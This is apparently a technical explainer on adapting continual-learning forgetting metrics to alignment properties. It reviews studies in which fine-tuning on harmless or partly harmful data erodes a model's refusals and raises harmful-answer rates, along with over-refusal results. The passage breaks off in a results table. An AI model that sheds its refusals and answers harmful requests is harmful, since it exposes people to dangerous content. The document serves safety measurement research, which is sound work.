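# Backward Transfer and Forgetting Metrics Applied to Alignment Properties

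## What the three metrics measure

Backward transfer, the forgetting measure and learning curve area come from continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how models learn one task after another. The first two measure how much of its earlier ability a model loses while it learns something new, and the third measures how fast it learns. Researchers devised all three for image classifiers, whose score is the share of test images they label correctly.

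The same question now comes up for language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and hold to certain values, and then they or their customers train them further on code, medical questions or legal texts. Refusal, honesty and adherence to values are alignment properties, meaning behaviours that developers train into a model and want later training to preserve. Whether metrics built for classifiers can show the loss of such a property depends on exactly what they compute.

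### Tasks in sequence and the score matrix

Ordinary training shuffles examples from all tasks together, whereas continual learning trains the model on one task at a time, with little or no return to earlier data. Each update for a new task changes weights that the old tasks also rely on, and nothing in the new data corrects those changes. The result can be catastrophic forgetting, a steep drop in performance on tasks the model had already learned to do well.

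*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) reports forgetting on twenty tasks made from rotated images of handwritten digits. A network trained on all the examples shuffled together reached an average accuracy of 0.83 after one pass and 0.89 after five. When the network learned the tasks one at a time, it reached 0.53 after one pass per task and 0.43 after five, so extra training on each task lowered its average accuracy.

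Their bookkeeping has become the usual one. Each of the T tasks has its own held-out test. After every training stage the experimenter runs all T tests and writes the results into a score matrix R, where R(i,j) is the score on test j after training stage i. The diagonal entry R(j,j) is the score on a task just after the model learned it. Entries below the diagonal belong to old tasks, and entries above it to tasks that the model has not yet met. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute three numbers from this table:

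- Average accuracy: ACC = 1/T × the sum of R(T,i) over i = 1, …, T.
- Backward transfer: BWT = 1/(T−1) × the sum of (R(T,i) − R(i,i)) over i = 1, …, T−1.
- Forward transfer: FWT = 1/(T−1) × the sum of (R(i−1,i) − b(i)) over i = 2, …, T, where b(i) is the accuracy of a randomly initialised network on test i.

ACC is the mean of the last row. BWT is the last row minus the diagonal, averaged over every task except the last, which has no later training to affect it. A negative BWT means that average performance on earlier tasks fell after later training, and a positive one means that it rose. FWT measures how much better the model does than an untrained network on tasks it has not yet been trained on.

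BWT should be reported with ACC because a method can forget nothing and still have low accuracy. In the rotated-digit experiment, training a separate small network for each task gave a BWT of zero, since each network did not change after learning its task, but an average accuracy of only 0.56. The method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed, which stores some old examples and blocks updates that would raise the loss on them, had a BWT of +0.05 and an accuracy of 0.86.

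Papers compute these metrics differently, which changes the results. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) divides the BWT sum by the number of tasks, although the sum has one term fewer, which shrinks every result. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which is BWT with the sign reversed. The definition of forward transfer has changed most, because a random network is a poor baseline for a pretrained language model. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts the score at stage 0, before the sequence starts. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) gives two versions, one measured against the base model and one against a model trained on the single task.

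### The forgetting measure

BWT uses two entries per task and ignores whatever happened between them. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected to exactly this. In their example a model scores 0.7 on task 1 after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as it learns three more tasks. The BWT calculation gives a loss of 0.2, although the model had at one point reached 0.8. They define forgetting on task j after stage k as

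f(j,k) = (the largest R(l,j) over l = 1, …, k−1) − R(k,j),

and the forgetting measure FM as the average of f(j,k) over the old tasks j = 1, …, k−1. Here the loss is 0.3. Lower is better, and a negative value means that the model now does better on old tasks than it ever did before.

An invented matrix with three tasks shows the two side by side.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
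| After task 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Average accuracy is (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.85)/3, or about 0.73. For BWT, task 1 contributes 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 and task 2 contributes 0.75 − 0.70 = +0.05, for an average of −0.075. For FM, the best earlier score on task 1 is 0.90, so forgetting is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. On task 2 it is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, and the average is 0.125. The gap between 0.075 and 0.125 comes entirely from task 1, where accuracy rose by 0.10 while the model learned task 2 and the model later lost that gain. Only FM includes the loss of that gain.

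FM is always at least −BWT, because the best earlier score is at least as high as the diagonal one. They are equal when the model's best earlier score on every old task came right after learning it. That seems to be common in practice. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports a BWT of −18.5% and an FM of 18.5% for ordinary fine-tuning of a Qwen3 model, and −4.3% and 4.3% for its own method.

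FM values from two papers may not be comparable if the papers take the maximum over different ranges of stages. *Riemannian Walk* starts the range at l = 1, which includes stages before the model had trained on task j, though the paper defines its accuracies only for tasks already learned. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) and *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, start it at l = j. The difference rarely matters for a network that starts from random weights, but it can matter for a pretrained model. If the model in the table had scored 0.80 on test 2 after task 1, before any training on task 2, FM would rise to 0.175 with the range starting at l = 1 but stay at 0.125 with the range starting at l = j.

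### Learning curve area

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had noted that an experimenter can test more often than once per task, so that each column of R becomes a learning curve. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, built a metric on that idea. They test the model after every mini-batch, the small group of examples that goes into one update. Z(b) is the accuracy on a new task after b mini-batches of that task, averaged over all T tasks. Learning curve area up to batch β is then

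LCA(β) = 1/(β+1) × the sum of Z(b) over b = 0, …, β.

Suppose one model scores 0.2 before training, 0.7 after one batch and 0.8 after two, while another scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Their LCA(2) values are 0.57 and 0.47, although their final scores are the same. The A-GEM experiments use β = 10 with ten examples per batch, so LCA covers the first hundred examples of each task. The A-GEM paper equates LCA(0), the average score before any training on the task, with Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer. This is nearly right, but forward transfer also subtracts the baseline b(i).

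LCA measures the acquisition of something new, which makes it an odd instrument for a property that the model should already have.

### What the formulas take for granted

For a sequence of image-classification tasks the following conditions mostly hold without anyone thinking about them.

- Each task has a moment at which the model learned it. BWT subtracts R(i,i), and without such a moment there is no R(i,i) to subtract. Developers usually instil refusal before the sequence of new tasks begins, often over several rounds of training.

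- The score is an accuracy. Every test item has a right answer, and the score is the share the model gets right. In *Riemannian Walk*, Chaudhry and colleagues allow other measures of correctness, such as the overlap score for image segmentation, so the formulas tolerate some change here. Accuracy also has its own defects. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) points out that each item is either right or wrong, while forgetting proceeds by degrees. Michel and colleagues worked out the scores of a classifier that guesses at random through five tasks of two classes each. Its accuracy falls from 50% to 10% as the number of possible labels grows, and its average forgetting comes out at 16%, although it never learned anything. A fixed set of harmful requests does not become harder in this way, so this distortion should not affect a refusal test.

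- Higher is better. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* states the condition outright. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and has to reverse the subtraction.

- Tasks may be averaged. All the tests share a unit, and a point lost on one matters as much as a point lost on another. Language-model papers already strain this: *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* averages classification accuracy with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score for generated text. *Beyond Static Models* warns that a high average can hide uneven results.

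- The sequence contains everything that matters. A behaviour that nobody tests has no column in R, and its loss cannot reach any of the summary numbers. The BWT and FM figures in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a paper about keeping models safe, describe accuracy on the downstream tasks. They do not cover refusals.

### Scores for alignment properties

The usual safety score is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. A judge model, either a classifier or a language model, labels each answer harmful or safe.

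Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured attack success rate (ASR) with 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and a classifier that HarmBench's makers trained for the purpose. They fine-tuned two released chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in sequence (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions), in all six possible orders. ASR rose every time, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. These increases show why alignment researchers took an interest in forgetting. The paper reports a forgetting figure only for the downstream tasks, where the mean loss under the same training was no more than 2.3 points.

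Harmless data here means data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal, as defined in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). The damage such data does to safety depends heavily on the task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this loss of safety as a case of catastrophic forgetting. They fine-tuned a safety-trained LLaMA2-7B on different tasks and measured an ASR of 66.0% after school mathematics problems, 46.4% after Python code and 6.2% after classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

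A higher ASR means a less safe model, but the BWT and FM formulas treat higher scores as better. With the released model as the starting point, a BWT-style subtraction on Mistral's raw ASR would give +16.6 points, which looks like an improvement, and the maximum in FM would select the least safe checkpoint in the model's history as its best. Using the safe response rate, which is 100 minus ASR, corrects this. Mistral's safe response rate falls from 47.9% to 31.3%. This rate differs from a refusal rate because an evasive or muddled answer can be harmless without being a refusal.

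A model that refuses everything has a perfect safe response rate, so researchers also report the over-refusal rate, the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses. *XSTest* (2023) is a small hand-written test of over-refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes it as containing 250 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of safe behaviour, mostly refusals, into Mistral's training, ASR fell to 1.0%, but the refusal rate on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard, a more difficult over-refusal test, rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the test. The released Llama-3-8B refused 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 72.4% of those in OR-Bench-hard.

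Scores for honesty and values are less settled. TruthfulQA, a widely used truthfulness test, asks questions that many people answer falsely and scores the model by the share of its answers that are true. Preference scores record how often people, or a model that stands in for them, choose one model's answer over another's. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of an existing model, includes a preference study with practising legal experts, who also wrote the prompts. A related quantity, the reward margin, is calculated from two given answers, so the model does not have to write one. It is how much more the model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does, in log-probability units. Unlike accuracy, preference scores and reward margins depend on the model chosen for comparison.

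Every score that relies on a judge is affected by the judge's errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that a keyword rule, a refusal classifier and a language model with written criteria can give different ASRs for the same answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* dropped keyword matching because a polite explanation that steers the user elsewhere is a refusal but contains none of the stock phrases.

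Even a fixed judge can have different error rates on different models, which makes their measured ASRs hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems differ only in how accurately the judge grades them, yet have expected ASRs of 0.60 and 0.46. The same thing can happen between two checkpoints of one model if fine-tuning changes its style. For example, if 20% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after fine-tuning, and the judge catches 90% of these each time but wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers before and 15% after, the measured ASR rises from 22% to 30%. Either metric would then record eight points of forgetting, although the true rate of harmful answers did not change.

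## Where alignment sits in the score matrix

Refusal has an unusual place in the score matrix because developers train it into the model before the sequence of new tasks begins. The table shows this for a model that a company trains on code, then medical questions, then legal texts, with a refusal test after every stage. M0 is the released model, and M1, M2 and M3 are the models after each task.

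| | Code test | Medical test | Legal test | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | not yet learned | not yet learned | not yet learned | learned earlier |
| M1 | just learned | not yet learned | not yet learned | learned earlier |
| M2 | learned earlier | just learned | not yet learned | learned earlier |
| M3 | learned earlier | learned earlier | just learned | learned earlier |

Every task column has one "just learned" entry. The refusal column has none, so BWT is undefined for refusal.

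FM gives a value for refusal, but it can badly understate the loss because the maximum in its formula runs over stages 1 to k−1, which leaves out M0. Suppose the safe response rate is 95% for M0, then 60%, 62% and 58% after the next three stages. The best score from stage 1 onwards is 62%, so FM is 4 points, although the model has lost 37 points since release, 35 of them during the first task.

Researchers have handled the missing entry in three ways. Some test alignment separately and compare each later model with M0, some do the safety training themselves and count it as the first task, and some make every task in the sequence an alignment task.

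### Alignment as a side test

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a set of side tests for chat models that learn new tasks. They trained five models on eight datasets in sequence, with 5,000 training examples per dataset. The datasets cover science questions, central-bank statements, summaries of council meetings, Chinese social media posts, simplified German news, Python code and two kinds of arithmetic problem. BWT in *TRACE* is computed only on these eight tasks, so it does not include the side tests.

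For what the models could do before the sequence, the benchmark has three further metrics: the General Ability Delta, the Instruction Following Delta and the Safety Delta. All three use one formula. With L safety datasets, and S(t,i) as the score on dataset i after t tasks,

Safety Delta after task t = 1/L × the sum of (S(t,i) − S(0,i)) over i = 1, …, L.

Unlike BWT, the formula gives every test the same baseline, the starting model in row 0. It therefore works for any property the model had at the start, regardless of who introduced it or when. The choice of starting model is a separate decision, and it matters a good deal.

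After ordinary training on the eight tasks, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's scores changed by −0.1 points on a test of factual knowledge, −22.6 on school mathematics, −10.1 on general reasoning, +9.8 on multilingual questions, +7.3 on reading comprehension and +0.3 on common sense. The General Ability Delta is the mean of these changes, −2.6, which is small compared with the fall in the mathematics score from 26.1% to 3.5%.

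*TRACE* also shows that BWT on the sequence can be positive while older abilities decline. Wang and colleagues tried replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training for each new one. With replay, BWT was positive for all five models (+0.2 to +2.6 points), but the General Ability Delta was negative for all five (−2.3 to −9.3). LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had the best BWT, but its mathematics score still fell to 3.0%.

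The safety result is weaker than the formula suggests because it uses a win rate in place of the Safety Delta. Wang and colleagues used 178 prompts from CoNa, a set of requests for hateful speech, and asked GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the original's. The resulting win rate already compares two models, so there is no S(0,i) to subtract. GPT-4 rated most pairs a tie for both LLaMA-2-Chat models tested, and Wang and colleagues concluded that training on general tasks leaves safety largely unaffected.

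That conclusion seems too strong. The prompts cover one kind of harm, and a tie means only that GPT-4 preferred neither answer. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the rise in ASR that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured on the broader requests in HarmBench.

### Safety loss without task forgetting

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports forgetting on the tasks and a separate safety test for the same training runs. It uses three released models, Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Each model learned Dolly (general instructions and answers), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MedMCQA (medical multiple-choice questions) and SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension), in that order. The researchers put Dolly first to reduce excessive refusal, so some drop in refusals during that stage was intended.

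BWT and FM in this paper cover only task accuracy, and they average over just two tasks because Dolly has no accuracy test and the formulas leave out the last task. With plain fine-tuning of LLaMA-3.1, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.4% just after learning to 24.6% at the end, while accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 60.1% to 59.4%. These changes of +1.2 and −0.7 points average about +0.25. The paper reports BWT as +0.2 and FM as −0.2, so neither metric shows forgetting on average.

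The safety test uses 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 judges the responses. The paper averages ASR over the checkpoints after all four stages and over three repeated runs. For the same plain fine-tuning of LLaMA-3.1, this average is 44.2%. In a separate experiment with the same requests, the released model had an ASR of 3.2%. A reader who saw only BWT and FM would miss these harmful answers and conclude that training had done no harm.

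The results for all three models under plain fine-tuning make the gap harder to dismiss as an accident of one run.

| Model | BWT (points) | FM (points) | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +0.2 | −0.2 | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.7 | 1.7 | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | −18.5 | 18.5 | 16.6% |

The model that forgot its tasks least had the highest ASR, and the model that forgot them most had the lowest. Three models are far too few to establish a trade-off, and they differ in size and in how their developers aligned them. But the table is enough to rule out using task forgetting as a proxy for loss of safety.

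BWT would also mislead someone choosing between training methods. The paper proposes training only on the examples in each batch whose gradient size, which measures how strongly an example would change the weights, is closest to the median. Examples with the largest gradients damaged safety most, and they tend to have very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens against 54.6 for the middle group. On LLaMA-3.1, the proposed method had the lowest ASR of the methods compared, 18.3%, but the worst BWT, −1.7. O-LoRA, which confines each task's updates to separate directions in the weights, had the best BWT, +6.4, but a higher ASR of 23.3%.

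Task order also matters a great deal. When LLaMA-3.1 was trained on randomly chosen examples, the ASR was 31.9% in the original order and 7.8% with GSM8K and MedMCQA swapped. An experiment with a single order can therefore give a very misleading estimate of how much safety a model will lose.

Average ASR does not measure forgetting because it does not subtract the released model's score. Its standard deviation is also large (22.5 points for plain fine-tuning of LLaMA-3.1), which the paper attributes to differences between the four stages. The missing baseline is a bigger problem for truthfulness. The paper reports TruthfulQA scores of 37.8% to 39.7% after plain fine-tuning but none for the released models, so readers cannot tell how much truthfulness any of the models lost.

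### Drift around the released model

The same paper defines a measure of alignment loss that does start from M0. It builds on the idea, from earlier work by ShengYun Peng and colleagues, that an aligned model sits in a "safety basin". This is a region of possible weight settings within which the model stays safe, and at its edge safety collapses suddenly. A score called VISAGE estimates the size of the basin. The experimenter shifts the model's weights by a random amount α in a random direction, measures the ASR of the altered model, S(α), and repeats this over 100 directions. VISAGE is the average of 100 − S(α), taken over the altered models whose ASR is below 100%. Alignment drift after stage t is then

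drift(t) = VISAGE(M0) − VISAGE(Mt).

This has the same form as the Safety Delta, with the sign reversed so that positive values mean loss. Unlike the Safety Delta, its score covers the safety of many models near Mt as well as Mt itself.

Drift can show changes that barely appear in ASR. Training LLaMA-3.1 on 3,000 Dolly examples with gradients near the median raised ASR only from 3.2% to 4.9%, but lowered VISAGE from 67.7 to 59.3. The same training raised Qwen2.5's ASR from 2.1% to 5.8% and lowered its VISAGE from 78.5 to 65.5. A model with a smaller basin should be easier to push into unsafe behaviour in the next round of training, which would make drift a useful early warning.

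The evidence for that is thin, though. The paper's formal goal is to keep drift below a tolerance after every stage, but it reports VISAGE only after one round of training on Dolly, never across the four tasks. It is still unknown whether a large drift after one task predicts a high ASR after the next. The measure also takes a lot of computation, because each value requires safety tests on many altered copies of the model.

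### Alignment as the old task

Alssum and colleagues created the missing diagonal entry by doing the safety training themselves. For task 1, they took pretrained models and trained them on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Task 2 used GSM8K problems, film reviews or Python code as the data of an imagined customer. The setup represents a service in which a provider aligns a model and customers then upload data to adapt it.

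With only two tasks, BWT has one term, the safety score after task 2 minus the safety score after task 1. FM has only one earlier stage to take its maximum over, so it equals BWT with the sign reversed. Both also match the Safety Delta in magnitude if the aligned model counts as M0. Treating safety training as a task therefore doesn't change the arithmetic, but it gives the experimenter more control, because they know exactly which data taught the model to refuse and can store some of it for later use.

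Alssum and colleagues do not give BWT or FM. Their results tables list ASR after task 2, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. For LLaMA2-7B the figures are:

| Method | After GSM8K | After film reviews | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
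| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

The three methods that keep ASR below 2% everywhere all store safety examples, numbering 5% of the customer's data, and use them during task 2. Dark experience replay also stores the aligned model's raw outputs on those examples and trains the new model to reproduce them. Refresh learning replays the examples and adds a step that makes the model partly forget less important information. A-GEM is a more efficient variant of the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed. The customer loses a modest amount of accuracy on GSM8K, where plain fine-tuning solved 24.8% of the problems and these three methods solved 22.0% to 22.6%.

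These results support the idea that the loss of safety is a form of forgetting, since methods designed against forgetting work well. However, a method that keeps training on refusals may simply be teaching safety again. Methods that store no safety examples are a better test, and their results are mixed. Learning without forgetting, which keeps the model's internal representations of the customer's data close to those of the aligned model, held ASR to 2.7% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety, left it at 44.8%.

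BWT doesn't distinguish between losing a habit of refusing and being taught to comply. When Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of the film reviews with harmful requests and compliant answers, ASR after plain fine-tuning rose from 6.2% to 78.3%. The safety score falls with or without the harmful data, and BWT would record both drops as loss. The distinction matters in practice, because learning without forgetting kept ASR on GSM8K at 2.7% with 10% harmful data, but ASR jumped to 55.6% with 20%.

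Dark experience replay also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With 10% harmful data in the GSM8K set, the model trained with replay had an ASR of 2.3% but refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, while the model trained with plain fine-tuning refused 1.3%. A score matrix for this design needs columns for both ASR and over-refusal, or it will make replay look better than it is.

Two features of the design limit what it shows about released chat models. There is only one later task, so it doesn't measure damage that builds up over several. Alignment is also a single stage of 10,000 examples, whereas commercial developers use several rounds and much more data. Refusals learned in a short stage may be easier to erase, in which case the plain fine-tuning figures would overstate the loss for a commercial model.

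The roles can also be reversed, with safety as the new task and general ability as the old one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the "alignment tax" as the general-ability score before safety training minus the score after it. A loss is therefore positive here, but negative in *TRACE*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for safety in two stages, first on example answers and then on preferences between answers. After standard training, the model scored 51.9% on an instruction-following test. It scored 64.0% when they removed from each safety update the part along directions important for general ability.

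Sun and colleagues also point out that the tasks in continual learning research usually share one training objective, while the stages of alignment change the objective as well as the data. The matrix entry recorded just after a stage may therefore mean something different for each stage.

### Alignment objectives as the tasks

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, make every task in the sequence an alignment task. They argue that a deployed model has to take on new preferences as norms and users change, without losing the old ones. Their six datasets are, in order, Capybara-Preferences (following instructions), HC3 (human-quality answers), a harmlessness set, a helpfulness set, Safe-RLHF (helpfulness within safety limits) and TruthfulQA. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Earlier work on sequential preference training had used two or three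 tasks.

The method has two parts. The first gives less weight to examples on which the model already clearly favours the preferred answer, so that training concentrates on pairs the model has not learned or has forgotten. The second halves the component of each new weight update that overlaps with earlier updates. The method also replays stored examples from earlier tasks.

Every task now has a true "just learned" entry, and Li and colleagues use the standard BWT formula without changes. The training goal concerns preferences, but the scores they enter into the formula do not measure whether the model still favours the preferred answer. *LifeAlign* (2025), the extended version of the paper, uses three scores that compare the model's own answer with a reference answer. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure overlap in wording, and the third is a grade from 1 to 10 given by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

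BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L are poor measures of harmlessness. A model may refuse a dangerous request in words unlike those of the reference refusal and score near zero on both. The judge's grade is a better measure, because its instructions for the harmlessness task ask for a refusal when the request is harmful and for help when it is safe. But the lowest grade, 1, covers both giving harmful information and refusing a safe request. A fall in the average grade could come from either failure, so BWT computed on these grades cannot distinguish between them.

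The three scores often disagree. The table gives BWT in points for Qwen-2.5-7B and the judge's average grade, on a percentage scale, over all six tasks at the end of training.

| Method | BWT on BLEU-4 | BWT on ROUGE-L | BWT on judge grade | Final judge grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −19.1 | −11.8 | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Experience replay | −6.3 | −0.4 | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| O-LoRA | −11.2 | −1.9 | −18.3 | 48.7 |
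| L2P | +0.7 | +1.6 | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +0.0 | +1.4 | +1.3 | 57.4 |

O-LoRA is close to the best methods on ROUGE-L but the worst of all on the judge's grade. The sign of BWT can also differ between metrics. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, LifeAlign had a BWT of +1.8 on BLEU-4 and −1.7 on the judge's grade. The table's final grade of 39.7 for plain sequential training does not match the six task grades published for it, which average 44.5. For the other methods in the table, the final grade matches the average.

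LifeAlign's advantage looks real on the judge's grade, where it ended slightly above a model trained on all six tasks together (57.0). It also kept a positive BWT (+0.5) when Li and colleagues reversed the task order. The reversal changed the baselines' BWT a lot, with experience replay going from −6.7 to −3.4.

A true diagonal lets the design separate a model that learned a preference and lost it from a model that never learned it. In a rough reconstruction from the published figures, the judge's grades for O-LoRA on the first five tasks average about 65 just after learning and 46 at the end. For L2P, which learns short prompts for each task, they average about 32 just after learning and 35 at the end. L2P has the better BWT only because it learned little that it could forget. For LifeAlign the averages are about 53 and 54, so it learned each preference less well than O-LoRA did at first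 but kept it far better. A side test that compares everything with M0 could show the final difference but not how it came about.

A sequence made up of alignment data does not closely resemble deployment. A company that adapts a released model usually trains it on code, medical records or customer conversations, and those tasks contain no examples of refusal. In the LifeAlign sequence, harmlessness is task 3, and Safe-RLHF, at task 5, trains the model to refuse harmful requests again. Replay adds more such examples. Alssum and colleagues found that even 50 stored safety examples, used with dark experience replay, held the attack success rate to 3.5% after GSM8K training with 10% harmful data. An alignment sequence contains thousands of these examples, so a backward transfer score near zero is weak evidence that refusal would survive a round of ordinary fine-tuning.

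The design does fit developers who revise their own preference training in rounds, adding a new policy or correcting an old one, and who are concerned about forgetting between rounds. It would fit the adaptation of released models better if ordinary tasks came between the alignment tasks and the released model's scores on every test were kept as row 0. Each alignment task would then have a diagonal entry, and the entries below it would show how code or medical training affected the property. None of the experiments described here combines the two kinds of task.

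## Choosing the reference checkpoint

BWT, FM and the Safety Delta all compare a model's score with the score of an earlier model, called the reference checkpoint, and they differ mainly in which earlier model they use. A company that has trained a released model on three new tasks has several saved models to choose from. It can instead compare the latest score with a fixed requirement.

| Reference | What the comparison measures |
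|---|---|
| The model before alignment training | How much of what alignment training added is still there |
| The released model, M0 | How far the behaviour has moved since release |
| The model after the first new task, M1 | What the later tasks did, leaving out the damage from the first |
| The previous stage | What the latest round of training did |
| The best checkpoint so far | How far the model is below its own best, though the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high |
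| A fixed threshold, such as a safe response rate of 95% | Whether the model is acceptable now, whatever its history |

M0 is the natural default for measuring whether fine-tuning has damaged the original model's alignment. It is the model the developer tested and released, and it stays the same however many tasks follow. M1 is listed mainly because experimenters use it by accident when they start the score matrix after the first new task.

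Studies of protective training methods often also compare the protected model with a control that had the same training without the protection. This comparison shows what the method achieved but not how much alignment is left, and the two are easy to confuse. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports that LLaMA-3.1 had an average ASR of 40.2% with elastic weight consolidation and 44.2% with plain fine-tuning. It also says that elastic weight consolidation "notably worsens safety" on this model, although the ASR was slightly lower than with plain fine-tuning. That claim could be true only against another reference, such as the released model.

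### The share of the alignment gain that remains

A loss in points can hide how much alignment training added in the first place. Suppose two models are both released with a safe response rate of 95% and both fall to 75% after fine-tuning. Before alignment training, the first scored 20% and the second 70%. The first has kept most of what alignment gave it, while the second is almost back where it started. Normalised retention expresses this as a fraction:

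retention = (S_t − S_pre) / (S_0 − S_pre),

where S_pre is the score before alignment training, S_0 the score of the released model and S_t the score after stage t. The first model's retention is 55/75, or 73%, and the second's is 5/25, or 20%. A value of 1 means that the whole gain is still there and 0 means that none of it is. Values below 0 mean that the model is worse than it was before alignment, and values above 1 mean that later training added to the gain.

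Retention describes how durable the alignment training was, not how risky the model is, since both models in the example now give harmful answers to 25% of harmful requests.

Retention depends heavily on S_pre, the base model's safe response rate. For an experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the researchers aligned a Llama 3.1 base model using direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The aligned model had an ASR of 0% on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples from the Alpaca instruction set raised this to 66.96%, and 5,000 examples raised it to 67.88%. The safe response rate therefore fell from 100% to about 33% after 100 examples. Retention would be 16% if the base model's safe response rate were 20%, 4% if it were 30%, and −12% if it were 40%.

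S_pre is also hard to measure well. A model without chat training continues text instead of answering, so it may respond to a harmful request with more questions or nonsense. A judge would label many such responses harmless, which would raise S_pre and make the alignment gain look smaller than it was.

The formula is unreliable when the denominator is small. If S_pre = 60% and S_0 = 64%, a later score of 61% gives a retention of 25%, and a later score of 58% gives −50%. On a test with 240 prompts, three points is about one standard error, so the ratio would mostly reflect noise.

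A negative denominator, which occurs when alignment training lowered the score, is worse because the ratio can look sensible but mean the opposite of what it seems to. For example, a model might answer 98% of harmless requests before alignment, 90% at release and 82% after fine-tuning. Retention is then (82 − 98)/(90 − 98) = 2, or 200%, although the model became less useful at every step. A cautious experimenter would report all three scores and compute the ratio only when alignment raised the score by several times its standard error.

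### One experiment against several references

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested for harmful answers at every checkpoint from M0 to M3, so their results can be read against almost any reference. Their three tasks (code, German news summaries and science questions) come from *TRACE* and have 5,000 training examples each. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, on each task and merged it into the model before the next task began. They compared four training conditions:

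- Plain fine-tuning uses only the task data.
- Experience replay adds 500 stored safety examples to every task and trains the model on the stored answers. Of these, 350 are harmful requests with refusals and 150 are harmless requests with helpful answers.
- Logit distillation uses the same 500 examples, but trains the model to reproduce M0's logits, the raw scores from which a language model chooses each next word.
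- The combined condition does both.

All four fit one loss function:

loss = task loss + β × replay loss + α × distillation loss,

with α and β each set to 0 or 1. The replay runs had more weight updates per task than plain fine-tuning (1,032 against 936), so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran a control with the longer schedule and no safety training. Its ASR differed from that of plain fine-tuning by at most 3.3 points on average, far less than the differences between plain fine-tuning and replay.

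The table gives the ASR on 240 HarmBench requests after each stage of plain fine-tuning. The released models (M0) had an ASR of 52.1% for Mistral-7B and 5.8% for Llama-3-8B.

| Order | Tasks | Mistral M1 | Mistral M2 | Mistral M3 | Llama M1 | Llama M2 | Llama M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | code, news, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| O2 | science, news, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
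| O3 | news, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| O4 | code, science, news | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| O5 | news, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| O6 | science, code, news | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

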